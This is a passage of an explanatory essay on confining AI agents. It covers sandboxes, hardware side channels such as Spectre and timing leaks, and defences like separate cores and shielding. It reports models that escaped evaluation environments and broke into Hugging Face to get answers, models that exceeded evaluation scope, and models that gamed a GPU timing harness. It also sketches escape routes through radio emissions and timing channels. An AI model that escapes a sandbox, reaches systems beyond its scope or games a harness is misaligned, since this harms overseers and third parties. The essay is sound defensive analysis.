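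Whether to hold the arithmetic fixed or test across variation depends on what the developer needs to know. A formal proof or an exact audit requires known arithmetic, so the developer has to accept the overhead of holding it fixed. For average behavior, testing across variation is probably enough and adds much less overhead in production. Anthropic mostly responded to its faults with this kind of testing, although it also replaced an approximate operation with an exact one.

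The two approaches can work together. A company could keep one slow, carefully checked version of a model as a reference, replay a small sample of real requests on it, and check that its probabilities match the production version's within a tolerance. If the reference takes twice as long as the production version, replaying 1 percent of requests adds about 2 percent to the computing bill. A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests and exceeds the tolerance would probably show up within the first 400 replays. A program can make the comparison, so no engineer would have to read a user's conversation to detect the fault.

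## Confining agents on hardware that leaks information

To confine an agent, a model that can run programs and use tools, a developer has to control everything the agent can sense or change. The usual method is a sandbox, which *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes as an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach.

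### The list behind a sandbox

A program normally opens a file or a network connection through the operating system, which checks the request against a set of rules. A sandbox tightens those rules, for example by allowing access to one folder and no network. For stronger separation, the agent can run in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. A program called a hypervisor runs several of these on one physical machine and keeps them apart.

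In either case, someone has to list the routes in and out. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) calls each route a port, and its proposed hypervisor must monitor and control every port visible to the model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy boxing, which *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) summarizes as containing an AI by limiting its sensors and actuators. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) adds that developers must be able to trust what they observe while testing the system.

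A running processor draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, and takes a certain amount of time for each task. Sandbox rules about files and networks do not cover these unmodeled properties of the hardware, so a sandbox can leak information through them even when it enforces every rule.

### What a program can learn from a clock

A side channel is a route by which such effects reveal information. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) note that researchers have extracted cryptographic keys and other secrets from a device's power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and sound. Those methods usually need measuring equipment near the device. A timing side channel, which leaks information through how long an operation takes, needs only a clock, so a program running on the machine can exploit it.

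Much of the research concerns caches, the small, fast memories where a processor keeps copies of recently used data. Fetching a value from main memory instead can take several hundred clock cycles. Programs running on the same processor often share a cache, so the time one program waits for data can depend on what another has just done. A program can therefore time its own memory accesses to guess what data another program has recently used, even if it cannot read that program's memory.

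The batch effect that Thinking Machines Lab measured is a similar leak, through numbers instead of timing, because a model's answer depended slightly on how busy the server was.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that let programs read data across boundaries that processors were supposed to enforce. Both involve work that a processor does early to save time and may later throw away.

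Spectre exploits speculative execution. When a program's next step depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor saves a checkpoint, guesses the next step and carries on. If the guess is wrong, the processor returns to the checkpoint and discards the results. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defenses against Spectre, explains that the discarded work also changes the cache, and that returning to the checkpoint doesn't undo those changes. Engineers had assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security, because the program never receives the discarded results, but Kocher and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover secrets from the changes left in the cache. Their attacks bypassed the separation between programs, as well as the sandbox in which a browser runs code from web pages. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system.

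The processors were following their specifications. An instruction set, the official description of a processor, defines the result of each instruction but usually not how long it takes or what it leaves in the cache. Programmers had relied on that description for security. Kocher and colleagues therefore called for new processor designs and for instruction sets that state which information a processor may leak.

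According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2018), the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected personal computers, mobile devices and the cloud. Meltdown potentially affected every Intel processor that executes instructions out of order, while Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. The first US notice, CISA's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2018), reported no known active exploitation at that time.

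CISA's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* describes Spectre as hard to patch because the flaw is in the processor's architecture, though also harder to exploit. By late January 2018 the page linked to about 40 advisories and patches from companies and software projects. Some patches slowed computers down by an amount that depended on the workload. Microsoft's early patches for some older versions of Windows introduced a flaw that let ordinary programs read and change the operating system's memory.

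CISA's *Side-Channel Vulnerability Variants 3a and 4* (2018) announced two more variants in May. A year after the first disclosure, the NSA's *Updated Guidance for Vulnerabilities Affecting Modern Processors* (2019) warned that attackers might bypass account permissions, protected memory and the boundaries between virtual machines. A sandbox for an AI agent normally relies on these protections.

### The argument from evolved circuits

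People found Spectre by studying processors, but the evolved circuits suggest that a search might find such leaks without understanding them. A sandbox controls a finite list of channels, but the searches at Sussex used radio waves and an oscilloscope that nobody had listed as inputs. A capable agent also looks for whatever works, so it might find a channel that its sandbox does not control.

Yudkowsky (2015) makes a general version of this argument in *Cognitive uncontainability*, which calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, provided the player can do nothing except place marks on the board. A program that could use its transistors as a radio might reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Yudkowsky argues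 that every computer is part of the physical world, which offers far more options than the game.

Other writers connect the argument to the circuits or suggest particular channels. *Animals vs Robots*, an article about superintelligence in How We Get To Next, retells the story of the evolved radio. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that sends radio waves from its circuits or signals in Morse code by varying the speed of its cooling fans. Mickens and colleagues worry that a model might study the hardware beneath its sandbox to learn how to escape.

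Researchers disagree about how much confinement can achieve. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier assessment that most researchers think confinement is impossible to maintain. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a completely leakproof system is impossible "or at least pointless", since people can learn nothing from a system that lets no information out. By contrast, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) says that methods from computer security should substantially reduce the risk of escape, though it presents containment as a tool for testing AI systems, not as a long-term solution.

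*On Controllability of AI* also describes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. The result has limited practical relevance because a sandbox doesn't have to decide this. It can block every request that its rules don't allow, whatever the program is designed to do. The proof also treats programs as abstract mathematics, so it doesn't cover information leaked by physical hardware.

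### How far the comparison holds

Layzell's search scored evolved circuits on the real board, so a circuit that happened to pick up a signal scored higher at once. An agent in a sandbox usually gets no such score for sending a faint signal out of the building. It would have to plan the whole link in advance, including a receiver outside to pick up the signal.

An agent also has less control over its hardware. Layzell's search could connect transistors in any combination, whereas an agent chooses instructions for a finished processor that follows the digital designer's rules. The agent can still change when the processor works and how hard, which affects its timing, power use, heat and radio emissions. (An agent that could configure an FPGA would be closer to the position of Thompson's search.)

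These objections are much weaker for timing. A program that times its own operations gets a result immediately and can repeat the measurement any number of times without outside help. Some agents also get feedback from real hardware during training. For example, the language models that wrote GPU code learned to exploit the way a harness measured the code's speed, though mainly through flaws in the harness's software.

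Agents can also start with knowledge that a blind search lacks, and they can read papers and processor manuals and write and run test programs. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) presents a system in which language models read documentation and suggest where a device might leak information. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to work out undocumented features of a processor by running experiments on it. Security researchers have also used reinforcement learning to discover cache-timing leaks, first with the AutoCAT system, according to *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025).

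People built all these systems to look for leaks, so they differ from an agent that finds one while doing another job. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* also warns that language models may invent behavior the device does not have, or suggest channels an attacker could not use in practice. Testing every suggestion takes a lot of work. An agent in a sandbox would face the same difficulties with less equipment, and its repeated tests might attract attention.

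The danger of a leak also depends on how much information has to pass through it. At one bit per second, a channel could reveal a 256-bit cryptographic key in just over four minutes, but copying a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years. A slow leak is therefore dangerous mainly when the machine holds a small secret, such as a password, that gives access to a faster channel, and an agent that learned the password would still need a way to use it.

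The evolved circuits are good evidence that a list of leakage channels can be incomplete, but weak evidence that an agent would build a radio. Timing leaks on shared hardware are a more realistic concern, because they are well documented and a program running on the machine can measure them.

### How sandboxes have failed so far

The public incidents of 2026 had more ordinary causes. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models had left an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The environment allowed network access only through a program that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the evaluation's answers. The designers knew about this route, but the program did not enforce the limits on it.

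The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They needed no special technique to reach the internet, and mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

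Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident with the same cause. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the evaluation in 9 of 43 runs, some of which affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, so the model didn't have to break out of anything.

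Anthropic also studies what its models do when a sandbox has known gaps. O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. This mainly tests whether a model will use an opening that engineers left, and gives much less information about whether it could find a channel they don't know about.

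None of these accounts mentions timing, radio or any other unmodeled physical effect, and there is no known public case of an AI agent leaving a sandbox through one. This suggests that configuration mistakes and software flaws are the more urgent problem. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence about what agents could do if those routes were closed, because an agent with an open internet connection doesn't need a difficult physical channel. Anthropic's large search could also have missed a physical channel, because it began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a physical channel might leave none.

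### Separate machines and separate cores

The most direct defense against leaks through shared hardware is to stop sharing it. An agent with a computer to itself has no cache in common with other programs, so it can't use one to learn about them. This costs more because cloud companies save money by running many customers' work on each machine. Language models depend on sharing even more than most programs, since a GPU runs most efficiently when it processes many requests in one batch.

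An agent on a separate computer still needs a supervising program, called a hypervisor. On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor and the programs it supervises can run on the same core, one of the processor's independent computing units, and leave traces in the same caches. Mickens and colleagues propose a processor with model cores that run only the agent's code and hypervisor cores that run only the hypervisor. Each kind of core has its own memory and caches, and no wiring connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory.

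The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, inspect its memory and switch it off. They can also erase leftover state in its caches and similar components, where a model might hide information for later use. A model core cannot access a GPU, disk or network directly. It writes each request to shared memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request and communicates with the device.

Mickens and colleagues add physical safeguards in case this separation fails. The system can disconnect its network and power cables, damage them so that someone has to replace them, or destroy the data center. Three of seven human administrators can impose tighter restrictions, but relaxing them takes five. If a hypervisor core and the administrators' console lose contact, the system shuts down and disconnects its cables.

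The *Guillotine* proposal would require new chips. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that it would make models more expensive to run, and suggest that laws could reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. They also describe their discussion of the threat as speculative, since the AI systems they have in mind did not exist when they wrote the paper. In 2016, *The AGI Containment Problem* had argued that the containment measures proposed by then seemed too burdensome for competing projects, and called for cheaper ones that would still reduce the risk.

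Running the agent and the hypervisor on separate cores still leaks some timing information. The agent must wait while a hypervisor core handles its request, and the length of the wait could depend on what else the supervisor is doing. Removing every such dependence would require cutting the agent off completely, which would make it useless.

### Coarser clocks, fixed times and shielding

When programs share hardware, a developer can make time harder to measure by rounding the clock that untrusted programs use or adding random errors to each reading. This slows a leak without necessarily stopping it, because a program can average out random errors over many readings. If the errors become ten times as large, the program needs about a hundred times as many readings to detect the same difference. That may be enough to make a slow leak impractical or the attempt easy to notice. But the defense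 also affects legitimate work, such as that of an agent writing GPU code, which has to time runs that last a fraction of a millisecond.

Another defense is to make an operation take the same time whatever data it handles. Cryptographers write code this way so that its speed doesn't depend on the secret key. A supervisor could similarly delay every answer to match the slowest one. If half of the requests take 1 millisecond and the other half take 5, this raises the average wait from 3 milliseconds to 5.

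Fixed-time code also depends on an accurate description of the processor. Even if a program's written steps never reveal a secret, a processor that guesses ahead can carry out steps the program would never take. *SoK* therefore examines defenses that account for speculative execution. They can only cover the kinds of speculation their designers know about, and the advisories of 2018 and 2019 show how quickly researchers found new ones.

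Shielding deals with signals that travel through the air or the power supply. A metal enclosure weakens radio waves, and power-line filters remove much of the electrical disturbance. Neither helps against timing leaks between programs inside the same enclosure. Filters also rarely remove everything, and a soldering iron stopped some of Layzell's oscillators despite filtering.

Developers can use any of these defenses before an agent has discovered a leak, so they can choose based on what the machine holds. If a computer has no passwords, other customers' data or network connection, little can leak through its cache, and ordinary isolation may be enough. There is a much stronger reason to pay for separate hardware when an agent would otherwise share a machine with valuable secrets. Moving the secrets to another machine is often easier than blocking every channel through which they might leak.
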